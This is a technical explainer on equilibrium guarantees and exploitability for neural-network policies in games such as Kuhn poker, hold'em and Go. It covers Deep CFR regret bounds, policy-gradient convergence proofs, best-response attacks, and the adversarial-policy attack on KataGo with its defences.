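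Allowing random choices does not always ensure that an equilibrium exists. Suppose the forgetful player chooses left or right twice and an opponent guesses the direction. The player scores 1 if both choices match and the guess is wrong, and 0 otherwise. A network that receives only the current observation gets the same input both times, so it chooses left with the same probability $p$ each time. It earns $(1-p)^2$ if the opponent guesses left and $p^2$ if the opponent guesses right. The best it can guarantee is 1/4, at $p = 1/2$. But the opponent cannot hold the player below 1/2, because against any way of guessing, either "always left" or "always right" earns at least that much. In an equilibrium these two amounts would be equal, so this game has none.

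The game loses its equilibrium because the network's set of policies is not convex, meaning that it does not contain every mixture of its members. The network can play "always left" or "always right", but it cannot toss a coin once before the game to choose between them and then stick to the result. A player who could do so would guarantee 1/2, and the game would have an equilibrium again.

A network that receives the full information state can have the same defect if it is too small. The simple Kuhn poker network whose betting score was $w \times \text{card} + c$ can bet almost only with Queens and Kings, or almost only with Jacks and Queens. An equal mixture of the two policies bets almost always with a Queen and about half the time with a Jack or King. The network cannot represent this mixture because its betting probability cannot rise and then fall as the card gets higher.

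Gidel, Balduzzi and colleagues (2020), in *A Limited-Capacity Minimax Theorem for Non-Convex Games*, proved that for any $\varepsilon > 0$, some pair of larger networks is an $\varepsilon$-approximate equilibrium. The proof starts with the set of all mixtures of the available networks, which is convex, so an equilibrium exists among the mixtures. A mixture of relatively few networks comes close to that equilibrium, and a single larger network can imitate such a mixture. The theorem requires payoffs that are linear in each player's policy, which holds when players mix over complete plans.

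This equilibrium is between players of limited capacity. It does not protect against an opponent whose policy lies outside the class, whereas exploitability is measured over all possible opponents.

Kuhn poker has no exact equilibrium when the players use softmax networks, however large. Calling a bet with the King is better than folding whatever the opponent does, so a player who calls with any probability below 1 could gain a little by calling more often. A softmax probability never reaches 1, but it can get arbitrarily close, so approximate equilibria still exist.

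### How much a small error can cost

Suppose the network's policy $\hat\pi$ is close to an equilibrium policy $\pi^*$ at every information state. A suitable measure of the distance is total variation, which is half the sum of the differences between the action probabilities:

$$\delta(s) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_a \left| \hat\pi(a \mid s) - \pi^*(a \mid s) \right|.$$

With two actions, this is the difference in the probability of either action. Let $\delta$ be its largest value over all information states, $T$ the largest number of decisions the player can face in a game, and $D$ the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs.

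Imagine two copies of the player in the same game, with the same cards and an opponent who makes the same random draws. One copy follows $\pi^*$ and the other $\hat\pi$. At each decision, the copies can coordinate their own random draws so that they choose the same action with probability at least $1 - \delta$. The chance that they differ anywhere in the game is then at most $T\delta$. If they never differ, they get the same payoff, and if they do differ, their payoffs are at most $D$ apart. Therefore

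$$u_1(\hat\pi, \pi_2) \ge u_1(\pi^*, \pi_2) - T\delta D \ge v - T\delta D \quad \text{for every } \pi_2.$$

This guarantee holds against all opponents, but it weakens quickly as the game gets longer. With 100 decisions and $\delta = 0.01$, the permitted loss is the whole payoff range $D$, which is the most any policy can lose. Using the exact chance of at least one difference, $1 - 0.99^{100}$ or 63 percent, hardly helps. In an even game where a win counts 1 and a loss −1, the bound then allows an average result of −1.27, which is worse than losing every game.

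A self-play game of Generals.io lasts about 730 turns. To guarantee an average result no worse than −0.1, the network would have to be within 0.00007 of an equilibrium policy in every situation.

The bound is nearly tight in the worst case. In some games, a single wrong move at any point loses. If the equilibrium policy never makes such a move and the network makes one with probability 0.01 at each decision, the network has only a 37 percent chance of making 100 decisions without a losing move. In most games, small errors do less damage. For example, suppose the second player in Kuhn poker bluffs with the Jack one percentage point too rarely and otherwise follows the equilibrium table. The bound allows a loss of 0.04 chips a hand, but a best response gains only 0.0033.

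Networks often differ from the policy they approximate by more than one percentage point. In Steinberger's comparison, for example, Deep CFR's average-policy network differs from the exact average by a mean total variation of about 0.09 after five actions. In a large game, nobody can measure the distance to equilibrium this way, because the equilibrium policy is unknown.

### Why a small average error is not enough

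What a developer can measure is an average over the situations that come up in self-play. The same argument with two copies gives a bound that uses averages:

$$\text{loss} \le D \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}\left[ \delta(s_t) \right],$$

where $s_t$ is the player's information state at decision $t$. The average is over games between the network and the opponent it actually faces. Self-play supplies the average for a different opponent, the network itself.

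Suppose a network plays perfectly except that its reply to one odd opening move always loses. The bad reply appears in only 0.1 percent of self-play games because the network rarely chooses that opening itself. An opponent who knows about it can play the opening every time and win every game.

An opponent can make situations that are rare in self-play more frequent, and the effect grows with each move the opponent makes. Only the opponent's move probabilities change, since the cards and the network's own moves are as likely as they were in self-play. If a situation requires four opponent moves that each have probability 0.01 in self-play, an opponent who chooses them deliberately makes it 100 million times as frequent. A training run of ten million games would probably never have reached it. The policy's average error in self-play could therefore be one in a hundred million, and the policy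 could still be completely exploitable. People and programs have beaten superhuman Go programs by steering them into unfamiliar positions.

This difficulty is smaller in single-player problems. If the environment's probabilities stay fixed, situations that were rare when the finished policy was tested will also be rare when it is used.

Tabular CFR copes with steering because the opponent is learning too. When the program updates the opponent, it tries all of the opponent's actions, including those the opponent's current policy avoids. A profitable action gets positive regret, so the opponent plays it more often, and the player's replies then receive larger corrections. Deep CFR's sampling keeps this mechanism, but the mechanism works only if the opponent's regret network predicts positive regret for the profitable action. Brown and colleagues note that the training loss covers only sampled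 information states and does not constrain the policy elsewhere.

### Deep CFR's regret bound

For tabular CFR, an average regret of at most $\varepsilon$ for both players means an exploitability of at most $\varepsilon$. Brown and colleagues proved that Deep CFR's regret also falls, but only to a level set by the network's error. With probability at least $1 - p$, the average regret after $T$ rounds with $K$ sampling passes each is at most

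$$\left(1 + \sqrt{\frac{2}{pK}}\right) \frac{N \Delta \sqrt{|A|}}{\sqrt{T}} + 4N \sqrt{|A|\, \Delta\, \epsilon_L}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of the player's information states, $\Delta$ the payoff range and $|A|$ the largest number of actions. The first term, which is the bound for sampled CFR, vanishes as training goes on, but the second does not. The quantity $\epsilon_L$ is the network's mean squared error in predicting the sampled regrets, minus the lowest error any function could achieve on the same samples.

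That subtraction matters because the samples are noisy. In the Kuhn poker example, the regret samples for calling with the Queen were +1.5 and −0.5, so even the best prediction, 0.5, has a mean squared error of 1. In a large game, nobody knows how much of the training loss comes from such noise, so $\epsilon_L$ is unknown too.

Flop hold'em has about $10^9$ information states and up to three actions. Suppose payoffs are scaled so that $\Delta = 1$, and the aim is to guarantee a regret of 0.01, or one percent of the payoff range. The second term then requires

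$$\epsilon_L \le \frac{1}{3} \left( \frac{0.01}{4 \times 10^9} \right)^2 \approx 2 \times 10^{-24}.$$

The typical prediction error would be the square root of this, about $10^{-12}$ of the payoff range, but networks usually compute with about seven significant digits. The first term is no easier to satisfy, since it requires about $3 \times 10^{22}$ rounds, whereas Brown and colleagues report results at round 450.

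The true requirement is probably stricter still. The proof appears to lose a square when it converts squared prediction errors into distances. The units point to the same slip: if payoffs are in chips, $\epsilon_L$ is in chips squared, and $\sqrt{\Delta\, \epsilon_L}$ is not an amount of chips. Restoring the square changes the second term to

$$4N \sqrt{|A|\, \Delta \sqrt{\epsilon_L}},$$

and the typical error would then have to be about $2 \times 10^{-24}$. The regret still falls to zero as the network's error does, only more slowly.

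Measured performance is far better than either version guarantees. Deep CFR's exploitability in flop hold'em averaged 18.5 thousandths of a big blind per player. A player in that game can win or lose at most seven big blinds, so this is 0.13 percent of the 14-big-blind payoff range. The theorem's bound is loose because it adds up the largest possible loss at every information state, as if an opponent could profit from a billion errors in the same game.

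The theorem also does not cover a memory that fills up, the heavier weights on later rounds, or the second network, which imitates the average policy. Any error in that imitation adds a further loss, and the only general limit on this loss is based on the largest error at any information state.

### Errors in regrets and errors in probabilities

Deep CFR's proof builds on earlier work about regret matching with estimated regrets. D'Orazio, Morrill and Wright (2019), in *Bounds for Approximate Regret-Matching Algorithms*, and D'Orazio, Morrill and colleagues (2020), in *Alternative Function Approximation Parameterizations for Solving Games*, tightened the existing bound and extended it to softmax policies. At a single decision with payoffs between $-U$ and $U$, the average regret of approximate regret matching after $T$ rounds is at most

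$$\frac{1}{T} \sqrt{4U^2\, T\, (|A| - 1) + 4U \sum_{t} \big\| R_+^{t} - \hat R_+^{t} \big\|_1},$$

where $R_+^t$ contains the true regret totals with negative values set to zero, $\hat R_+^t$ contains the network's estimates, and the double bars add up the absolute differences over the actions. A softmax policy with temperature $\tau$, which plays each action in proportion to $e^{R/\tau}$, has an average regret of at most

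$$\frac{\tau \ln |A|}{T} + \frac{2U^2}{\tau} + \frac{2U}{T} \sum_t \big\| \pi^t - \hat\pi^t \big\|_1.$$

The error in the regrets is under a square root in the first bound, for regret matching, whereas the error in the action probabilities has no root in the second, for the softmax. With $U = 1$, if the estimated regrets are off by a total of 0.01 for every round played so far, the first bound levels off at 0.14. If the softmax probabilities are off by a total variation of 0.01 in every round, the last term of the second bound is 0.04.

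The same error in the regrets can greatly change the softmax's probabilities when $\tau$ is small, so the softmax is not necessarily safer. D'Orazio and colleagues conclude that the better choice depends on how large the regrets become. In their experiments with linear predictors on Leduc Hold'em and Goofspiel, regret matching did better when the approximation was accurate, and the softmax could do better when the approximation was poor.

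The bound for a whole game is roughly the single-decision bound multiplied by the number of information states. The multiplication matters little in Kuhn poker, but in flop hold'em it makes the bound too large to be useful.

### Convergence proofs for policy gradients

Policy gradient methods need a different kind of proof, because their users want the last policy rather than an average. *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2024) gave the first such result for two-player zero-sum games with hidden information, proving that at least one policy produced in training comes close to the equilibrium of a regularised game. Finding that policy requires measuring exploitability during training, and Fan and Farina note that best responses are difficult to evaluate in large games.

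Kalogiannis and Farina (2025), in *Policy Gradient Methods Converge Globally in Imperfect-Information Extensive-Form Games*, proved that the last policy converges. This is hard to prove because the payoff is not a concave function of the action probabilities, so gradient steps could in principle get stuck at a poor policy. For example, if the first player in Kuhn poker checks the Queen with probability $c$ and then calls a bet with probability $k$, the payoff contains the product $ck$, and such products make it non-concave.

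The sequence form uses the variables $c$ and $x = ck$, which makes the payoff linear in both. A player can recover $k = x/c$ as long as $c$ is not zero. When $c$ is close to zero, changing $k$ has almost no effect on the payoff, so the gradient with respect to $k$ is close to zero even if $k$ is badly wrong.

Kalogiannis and Farina therefore make the players explore. At the start of each game, with probability $\gamma$, a player picks one of their own information states at random and plays the actions that lead towards it, then continues with the current policy. Every action also keeps a minimum probability. With these rules and a regularisation term, the payoff $f$ satisfies a condition of the form

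$$f^* - f(\pi) \le C\, \|\nabla f(\pi)\|^2,$$

where $f^*$ is the best payoff available against the current opponent. This is the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition (the actual proof uses a version for restricted policies). If the slope is nearly zero, the policy is nearly optimal, so gradient ascent has no poor resting places.

The players update in turn, and one learns faster than the other. The fast learner stays close to a best response, so the slow learner in effect improves its payoff against a worst-case opponent. The final policies then form an approximate Nash equilibrium. Kalogiannis and Farina proved this for three update rules, including a softmax version and one related to PPO.

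The main restriction is that the policy has a separate parameter for every action at every information state, which makes it a table of scores adjusted by gradient steps. The paper describes the softmax version as a step towards a guarantee for networks, but the proof does not cover shared parameters.

The computation required is polynomial in several quantities, including $1/\varepsilon$, $1/\gamma$ and $2^d$, where $d$ is the depth of the game tree. Kalogiannis and Farina treat $2^d$ as polynomial in the size of the game, which is right for trees that branch at every move. In a game with 100 moves, $2^d$ is about $10^{30}$. In large games, the exploration rule also rarely directs play towards any particular information state. With a billion information states per player, it does so with probability $\gamma/10^9$.

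The proof for NashPG likewise covers only an idealised method, which computes exact updates over the entire game. Yu and colleagues showed that each round of this method brings the policies strictly closer to an equilibrium, and that the process converges to one. In their comparison of algorithms, they list the guarantee as "Asymptotic" (convergence without a stated speed) for the idealised method and "None" for the network version. They also list an asymptotic guarantee for regularised Nash dynamics, but add that it does not carry over directly to the version with networks.

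When the method measures distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, as the network version does, even the idealised theorem as stated requires an equilibrium that gives every plan a positive probability. Many games have no such equilibrium. In every equilibrium of Kuhn poker, for example, a player holding the King always calls a bet, so plans that fold the King have probability zero.

None of these theorems applies to the networks that Rudolph and colleagues trained, so the evidence that policy gradient methods work with networks is experimental.

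### Hidden convexity

Other research aims to extend the proofs to the network's parameters. The payoff is a complicated function of the parameters, but it can still be a simple function of the policies they produce. If the payoff is concave in one player's policy and convex in the other's, the game is called hidden convex–concave.

*Solving Min-Max Optimization with Hidden Structure via Gradient Descent Ascent* (Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Piliouras, 2021) analyses training in which both players follow the gradient in infinitely small steps. If the hidden game is strictly convex–concave, meaning curved for at least one player, training converges to its solution from suitable starting points. If the payoff is linear in each policy, as in matching pennies, training can circle the solution forever. Adding a regularisation term supplies the missing curvature and makes training converge,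 but to the solution of a slightly altered game. The magnets in regularised self-play have the same effect.

Suitable starting points are necessary because a parameter can get stuck where the network's output stops responding to it. Flokas and colleagues also assume that each output has its own separate set of parameters. This excludes the softmax, in which every probability depends on all the scores.

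*Exploiting Hidden Structures in Non-Convex Games for Convergence to Nash Equilibrium* (Sakos, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues, 2023) drops that assumption and proves convergence for an algorithm with finite steps. The algorithm corrects each gradient step for how the network distorts changes in its parameters. In the paper's rock-paper-scissors test, two small networks both reached the equilibrium, in which each move has probability one third.

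Their proof requires that any small change in the policy can be produced by some small change in the parameters. A network therefore needs at least as many parameters as the policy has free probabilities, which makes it at least as large as the table it was meant to replace. This condition is easy to meet in rock-paper-scissors, where the three probabilities add up to one and so only two are free. Deep CFR's network for flop hold'em is about 10,000 times too small to meet it.

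### Very wide networks

*Solving Neural Min-Max Games* (Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, December 2025) proves that ordinary alternating gradient steps converge when the players' networks have one hidden layer, random starting parameters and enough width. A wide network starts in a region where its outputs respond to changes in every direction, and the paper shows that the parameters move too little during training to leave that region. The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition therefore holds throughout training, and the distance to equilibrium shrinks by a constant factor per step.

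The required number of hidden units grows as

$$\frac{n^3}{d_{\text{in}}},$$

where $n$ is the number of different inputs in the training data and $d_{\text{in}}$ the length of each input. Comparable results for ordinary training with a single objective need a width that grows only in proportion to $n$.

In Leduc Hold'em, if each of a player's 468 information states counts as one input of 30 numbers, the formula gives about 3.4 million hidden units, before any constant factors. With three outputs, the network would have over 100 million parameters, in place of a table with 468 rows. For flop hold'em, with half a billion information states per player and inputs of 100 numbers, the formula gives about $10^{24}$ hidden units.

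Leduc would not satisfy the other conditions either. The theorem requires a payoff in which the two networks' outputs interact linearly, plus a curved term for each player, such as a regularisation penalty. A game in which each player acts once can have this form. If a player acts several times, the payoff contains products of that player's own action probabilities, like $ck$ above, so it is not linear in the network's outputs. The theorem's networks also end in a linear layer with no softmax. The theorem also assumes that an equilibrium exists among the networks' parameters, although Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis argue that this assumption is mild when the parameters are bounded.

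Weak regularisation also slows training. The number of steps grows with the inverse cube of the curvature, so halving the penalty to get closer to the true equilibrium can multiply the training time by eight.

Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis consider their random starting parameters realistic and their alternating updates a minor restriction. They see architecture as the main gap between their conditions and common practice, since practical networks have many layers of fixed width. Their result helps explain why training networks against each other often works better than the worst cases suggest, but it provides no guarantee for any of the poker, Stratego or Generals.io programs.

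An exact measurement of exploitability, by contrast, gives the same assurance for a network as for a table.

| Guarantee | Condition | Does it hold for a deep network? |
|---|---|---|
| An exact equilibrium exists | The available policies form a closed, convex set of mixtures over plans | Not in general |
| An approximate equilibrium exists | The network is large enough | Yes, but the size needed is usually unknown |
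| The loss is at most $T\delta D$ | The policy is within $\delta$ of equilibrium at every information state | Yes, but it is empty in long games, and $\delta$ is unknown in large ones |
| A small average error means a small loss | The opponent leads play to the same situations as self-play | No, because the opponent can steer |
| Deep CFR reaches low regret | The excess prediction error is close to zero and the memory holds every sample | In principle, but the bound is empty in large games |
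| The last policy from policy gradient training is near equilibrium | Separate parameters for every information state and action, plus exploration and regularisation | No |
| Training the network's own parameters converges | One very wide hidden layer, linear interaction between outputs, and a curved term for each player | No |
| The average loss is at most the measured exploitability when players alternate seats | An exact best response | Yes, if the game is small enough to compute one |

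## Measuring how exploitable a trained policy is

No theorem gives a useful limit on a deep network's losses, so any assurance has to come from testing the finished policy. The strongest test calculates an exact best response, which is practical only in small enough games. In larger games, researchers train or design an opponent to beat the policy, or play matches. These weaker tests can prove that a policy is exploitable but not that it is safe.

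### Exact exploitability

When one player's policy is fixed, a program can find the other player's best response in a single pass through the game tree, working back from the end. At each of the responder's information states, it calculates every action's counterfactual value, as CFR does, and keeps the action with the highest value.

Suppose a network plays second in Kuhn poker and follows the equilibrium table, except that it bluffs with the Jack one time in five instead of one in three. The first player holds the Queen, has checked and faces a bet. Each deal has probability 1/6, so the history with the Jack has weight $1/6 \times 1/5 = 1/30$, and the history with the King has weight 1/6. The two actions are worth

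$$\text{fold: } -\tfrac{1}{30} - \tfrac{1}{6} = -\tfrac{1}{5}, \qquad \text{call: } \tfrac{2}{30} - \tfrac{2}{6} = -\tfrac{4}{15},$$

so the best response folds. The program has to add up the histories before it picks an action. Picking separately for each history would be strategy fusion, and the exploitability would come out too high.

The pass then moves back to the opening decision. Checking the Queen also wins 1 chip whenever the network checks a Jack, which adds 2/15, so checking is worth $2/15 - 1/5 = -1/15$. Betting is worth −1/6, so the best response checks. The same steps give −1/3 for the Jack and 7/18 for the King. The three values add up to −1/90 of a chip per hand, compared with −1/18 in equilibrium, so the first player gains about 0.044 chips a hand from the network's mistake.

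A second pass does the same for the other seat. The exploitability formula combines both results, and the value of the game cancels out. A test of only one seat is harder to interpret because its result has to be compared with that value. In phantom tic-tac-toe, for example, the first player wins 0.67 per game on average in equilibrium. An opponent who moves second and loses only 0.5 has therefore found a weakness.

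Rudolph and colleagues released exp-a-spiel, the program they used to compare training methods. It takes at most about 90 seconds to measure a policy's exploitability. Most of its five games have billions of histories, so it uses the sequence form and computes payoffs as needed instead of storing the game tree.

In the four games on a 3×3 board, the program divides the work among processor threads after the first two moves, which can be played in 81 ways. In liar's dice, the dice are rolled only at the start and every bid is public, so the program can work out the payoffs for all possible rolls together at each point in the bidding. The program also calculates the exact average result of a match between two policies, rather than estimating it from sampled games.

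An exact exploitability value bounds a policy's average loss against any opponent, but it does not measure how hard the policy's weaknesses are to find. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues point out in *Approximate Exploitability* (2020) that a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play is exactly as exploitable as a program that always resigns. They suggest also measuring how much training an opponent needs to beat the policy.

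### Training an opponent against the policy

In a game too large for exact calculation, researchers freeze the policy and train an attacker against it with any single-player learning method. If the trained attackers are $\hat b_1$ and $\hat b_2$, then

$$\frac{u_1(\hat b_1, \pi_2) + u_2(\pi_1, \hat b_2)}{2} \le \mathrm{expl}(\pi_1, \pi_2),$$

because no attacker can earn more than a best response. An attacker that wins 0.3 per game proves that the exploitability is at least 0.3, but the true figure could be 0.9. A weak attacker therefore makes the policy look better than it is.

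Timbers and colleagues tested their method on Leduc Hold'em, where the exact exploitability is known, to see how much an attacker can miss. Their attacker combined a neural network with search, and sampled the opponent's hidden card with the exact probabilities implied by the opponent's policy. It found 86 percent of the exploitability of a random policy and 93 percent for a policy trained by policy gradient. It took 150 seconds, whereas computing an exact best response to a tabular policy in Leduc takes 30 millionths of a second.

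An attacker can also fail completely. In chess, Timbers and colleagues trained attackers against their own copy of AlphaZero, a program that learns by self-play and search. The attackers learned to beat the version trained for 50,000 steps, but not those trained for 100,000 or more. The researchers think the attackers never won a game against the later versions and so had nothing to learn from. Their failure is therefore not evidence that the later versions were free of weaknesses.

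Yu and colleagues tested NashPG in this way in liar's dice, Battleship and no-limit hold'em. They gave each attacker the same network design as the policy under test and trained it with PPO for 10,000 updates, 4 percent of the 250,000 used to train the policy. They state that the result is only a lower bound on exploitability. Training the attackers the same way for every method makes the comparison fairer, but a policy can still score well because its faults take longer to find. As a check, the researchers also played 1,024-game matches between the methods, which gave broadly the same ranking.

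Attackers exploited policies much more successfully in the Street Fighter II experiments in Ding's (2026) thesis, *Reinforcement Learning*. The policies were trained with methods including fictitious self-play, PSRO, and league training, in which some members of a population specialise in exploiting the others. Ding then trained a PPO attacker against each method's highest-rated policy until the attacker stopped improving.

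Each policy's attacker won between 88 and 100 percent of the time. The highest-rated policy on the left side of the screen, which came from league training, lost 94 percent of the time. People could also beat the policies fairly consistently by defending and kicking low at the right moment. The attackers' win rates are strong evidence that the policies are exploitable, because a successful attack requires no assumption about the attacker's quality. They are weaker evidence of how the training methods compare, since most of the differences are only a few percentage points.

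### Local best response in poker

*Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) introduced local best response, an attack that needs no training and takes less computation than the trained attacks that later became common. It uses the tested policy's action probabilities for every possible private hand to update the probability of each hand after every action. It then picks the action with the highest expected payoff, assuming that neither player will bet again.

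Let $P$ be the pot, $f$ the probability that the opponent folds to a bet of size $a$, and $w$ the chance of winning against the hands that do not fold. If there is no earlier bet to match, betting is worth

$$f P + (1 - f)\big(w (P + a) - (1 - w)\, a\big).$$

Suppose the pot is 10 big blinds and the attacker would win 55 percent of the time by checking to the end. Checking is then worth 5.5 big blinds. If a bet of 10 makes the opponent fold 40 percent of the time, and the attacker wins 45 percent of the time when called, betting is worth 6.1 big blinds, so the attacker bets.

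Lisý and Bowling used local best response to test leading no-limit poker programs, including the second and third finishers in the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition. Less than 0.024 big blinds per hand had separated the top three in their matches. Local best response won more than 3.18 big blinds per hand from every competition program tested, over four times the 0.75 that a player loses by folding every hand. Most of the weakness came from the programs' card abstraction.

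The same study shows that a lower bound can be far below a policy's true exploitability. Against the University of Alberta's 2013 program, the attacker won 619 when it could choose among 56 bet sizes from the start, but 5,062 when it had to check or call through the first two betting rounds. The attacker bets greedily, so when it could bet from the start, it made opponents fold before they had put in much money.

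Another program distinguished every hand but considered only two bet sizes. When local best response was limited to the same sizes, it lost 536 to this program, although a true best response with those sizes would have won 90. When local best response could use other bet sizes in the last two rounds, it won 2,403.

Trained attackers and local best response can miss different weaknesses in a policy. Timbers and colleagues compared the two in heads-up hold'em against crude policies whose exploitability is known.

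| Policy under test | Share found by the trained attacker | Share found by local best response |
|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 100% | 99.7% |
| Always calls | 69% | 99.1% |
| Acts at random | 98.9% | 64.6% |

Local best response did well against the player who always calls because it assumes future play will be close to that. Using several attackers and reporting the highest result gives a better lower bound on exploitability than using one. *OpenHoldem* (2020), a benchmark for no-limit poker, describes both kinds of attacker. Both track every hand the opponent might hold, which is impossible in Stratego, whereas a PPO attacker like the one used for NashPG only has to play games.

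### What matches can show

A match is also a lower bound. If an opponent wins an average of 0.1 per game over both seats, the loser's exploitability is at least 0.1. The result says almost nothing about the winner, as four policies for rock-paper-scissors illustrate:

| Policy | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Average result against the other three | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | +0.01 | 0.1 |
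| B | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.08 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | +0.07 | 0.7 |
| Equal thirds | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |

B beats A by 0.04 per game, C beats B by 0.28, and A beats C by 0.07. C wins the tournament although it is the most exploitable, and the unexploitable policy comes third. If A, B and C were successive versions of one program, each new version would beat the previous one but be more exploitable.

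Even a near-perfect opponent can understate how exploitable a policy is, because an equilibrium policy is not chosen to exploit a particular opponent. When Timbers and colleagues had an almost exact CFR+ policy play Leduc against the policy trained by policy gradient, the CFR+ policy won only 30 percent of what a best response would have won. In the 2016 poker competition, Slumbot beat Act1, but local best response won more from Slumbot than from Act1.

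Matches are more informative when the opponent has both the opportunity and a reason to look for weaknesses, as Niemeijer did against Ataraxos. A trained attacker searches for weaknesses over far more games than a person can play.

### The attack on KataGo

The best-known attack of this kind was on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Go players take turns placing stones to surround territory, and capture a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained attackers that could run KataGo's network on any position but not see its parameters.

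The attackers started from random parameters and played against a frozen KataGo, learning only from their own moves. When an attacker searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. An untrained attacker would lose every game against the full program, so training began with early versions of KataGo and moved on to later ones as the attacker improved. After that, the researchers gradually increased how much KataGo searched.

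The first attacker won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. When the researchers barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

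They repeated the attack against the patched program. The new attacker was trained with 14 percent as much compute as KataGo and found a different weakness. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo's estimate of its winning chances usually stays above 99 percent for most of the game, and it often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

| Positions KataGo searches per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
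|---|---|---|
| None (patched) | 100% | 1,048 |
| 4,096 (patched) | 95.7% | 1,052 |
| 4,096 (unpatched) | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million (unpatched) | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million (unpatched) | 72% | 50 |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 positions per move. More search helps, but KataGo could still be exploited when it searched 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour per move on a good home computer.

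The attackers lose to human amateurs. KataGo beats professionals, who would easily beat those amateurs, so the results form a cycle like the one among A, B and C. Without further training, the second attacker also won 6.1 percent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from the game records and, without a computer's help, won over 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

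### How the defences fared

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 percent of its self-play games from positions with such rings. By May 2023, the original attacker lost all 50 games against a new network that searched only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against this network, and the attacker won 47 percent of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

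Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- They trained new attackers against later KataGo networks, which had seen more of the ring positions.
- They alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds.
- They replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small patches, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

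| Defended program | Positions searched per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, December 2023 network | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions, May 2024 network | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds, separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

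All the attackers in the table used some form of ring. Another attacker used a new strategy and won 91 percent of games against the December 2023 network at 512 positions per move. It got KataGo to give away two stones needlessly, in a position where the rule against repeating earlier positions stopped KataGo from recapturing.

The defences made attacks harder, and training KataGo to resist any one fixed attacker took little compute. But resistance to old attackers did not carry over to new ones, even when the new ring looked much the same to a person. The nine-round experiment also shows that a weak attacker can make a policy look less exploitable than it is. The defenders from rounds 5, 6 and 8 did fairly well against the attackers trained for them, but the last attacker beat all of them. Tseng and colleagues think the earlier attackers had got stuck during training.

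Later in 2024, *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* used the ring attacker to test how well networks that mix convolutional and transformer layers use information from the whole board. No published Go program seems to withstand newly trained attackers yet.

### Would equilibrium training have helped?

KataGo's network learns to imitate the results of its own search in self-play, rather than to approximate a Nash equilibrium by a regularised method such as DeepNash's. Wang and colleagues suggest that CFR, regularised methods or training against a population might be more robust. Tseng and colleagues add that PSRO or DeepNash's method might discover strategies like the ring attack during training and learn to counter them. Neither group tested these suggestions.

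The reply is fair, but regularisation alone may not be enough. A magnet damps cycling, but KataGo's problem is that its network misjudges positions that self-play rarely produces and an opponent can create. A magnet would make unusual moves more common by keeping play more random, but random moves would probably still rarely build a large ring and then surround it.

The existing measurements do not settle the question. Networks trained with regularised methods were still clearly exploitable in games on a 3×3 board. PSRO, one of the suggested alternatives, did not prevent its policies from being exploited in Street Fighter. Strong results against people do not prove that a policy is hard to exploit either. KataGo had been public since 2019 and many professionals used it, yet Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the weaknesses they found before their work.

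A fair test would put a similar effort into attacking a program trained by a regularised method. The Generals.io program trained for a week, so 14 percent of its training compute is about one day on the same machines.

### Symptoms and likely causes

Tests during training can also help identify why a policy remains exploitable. The causes below are the first to check, and several can occur together.

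- Scores against a fixed set of opponents rise and fall in waves. The regularisation is probably too weak for the step size. In Ding's experiments, players who trained only against the current opponent improved at first, then oscillated around their peak ratings.
- The policy nearly always picks the same action where an equilibrium has to mix. The entropy weight may be too low, or it may have shrunk too early in training.
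- Training is stable, but exploitability levels off well above zero. A fixed magnet may be too strong, or a moving magnet may need more rounds.
- New versions beat old ones while exploitability rises. The policy is probably learning to exploit its recent opponents, as C exploits B.
- The average policy is much less exploitable than the last iterate. The policies are probably still circling the equilibrium, so either the average should be used for play or the regularisation should be stronger. If the average is the worse of the two, poor early policies may have too much weight in it, or the network that imitates it may be inaccurate.
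- The attacker's winnings are still rising when its training ends, or they differ widely between runs. The attacker needs more training before a low result means much.

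## General-sum games and games with many players

The guarantees described so far assume two players with opposed interests. In other games, most of them fail even for an exact table, so they cannot carry over to a network that approximates the table.

### Which equilibrium to play

Two drivers approach each other on an unmarked road. Each earns 1 if both keep left or both keep right, and each loses 10 if they choose different sides and crash. "Both left" and "both right" are equilibria, and self-play can settle on either. If one program learns to keep left and another, from a separate training run, learns to keep right, each has zero exploitability when paired with its own copy, but the two crash when paired with each other. In a two-player zero-sum game, pairing equilibrium strategies from separate training runs does not lower either player's expected payoff.

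More precise computation does not help, because both policies already belong to exact equilibria. The drivers need something outside the payoffs, such as a law or a custom, to select one equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán describes the same problem in games where all players share a single payoff. A planner who controls everyone can treat such a game as a single-player problem over joint actions (one action for each player). This gives the best payoff, but separate players still do not know which of several equally good joint actions the others will choose.

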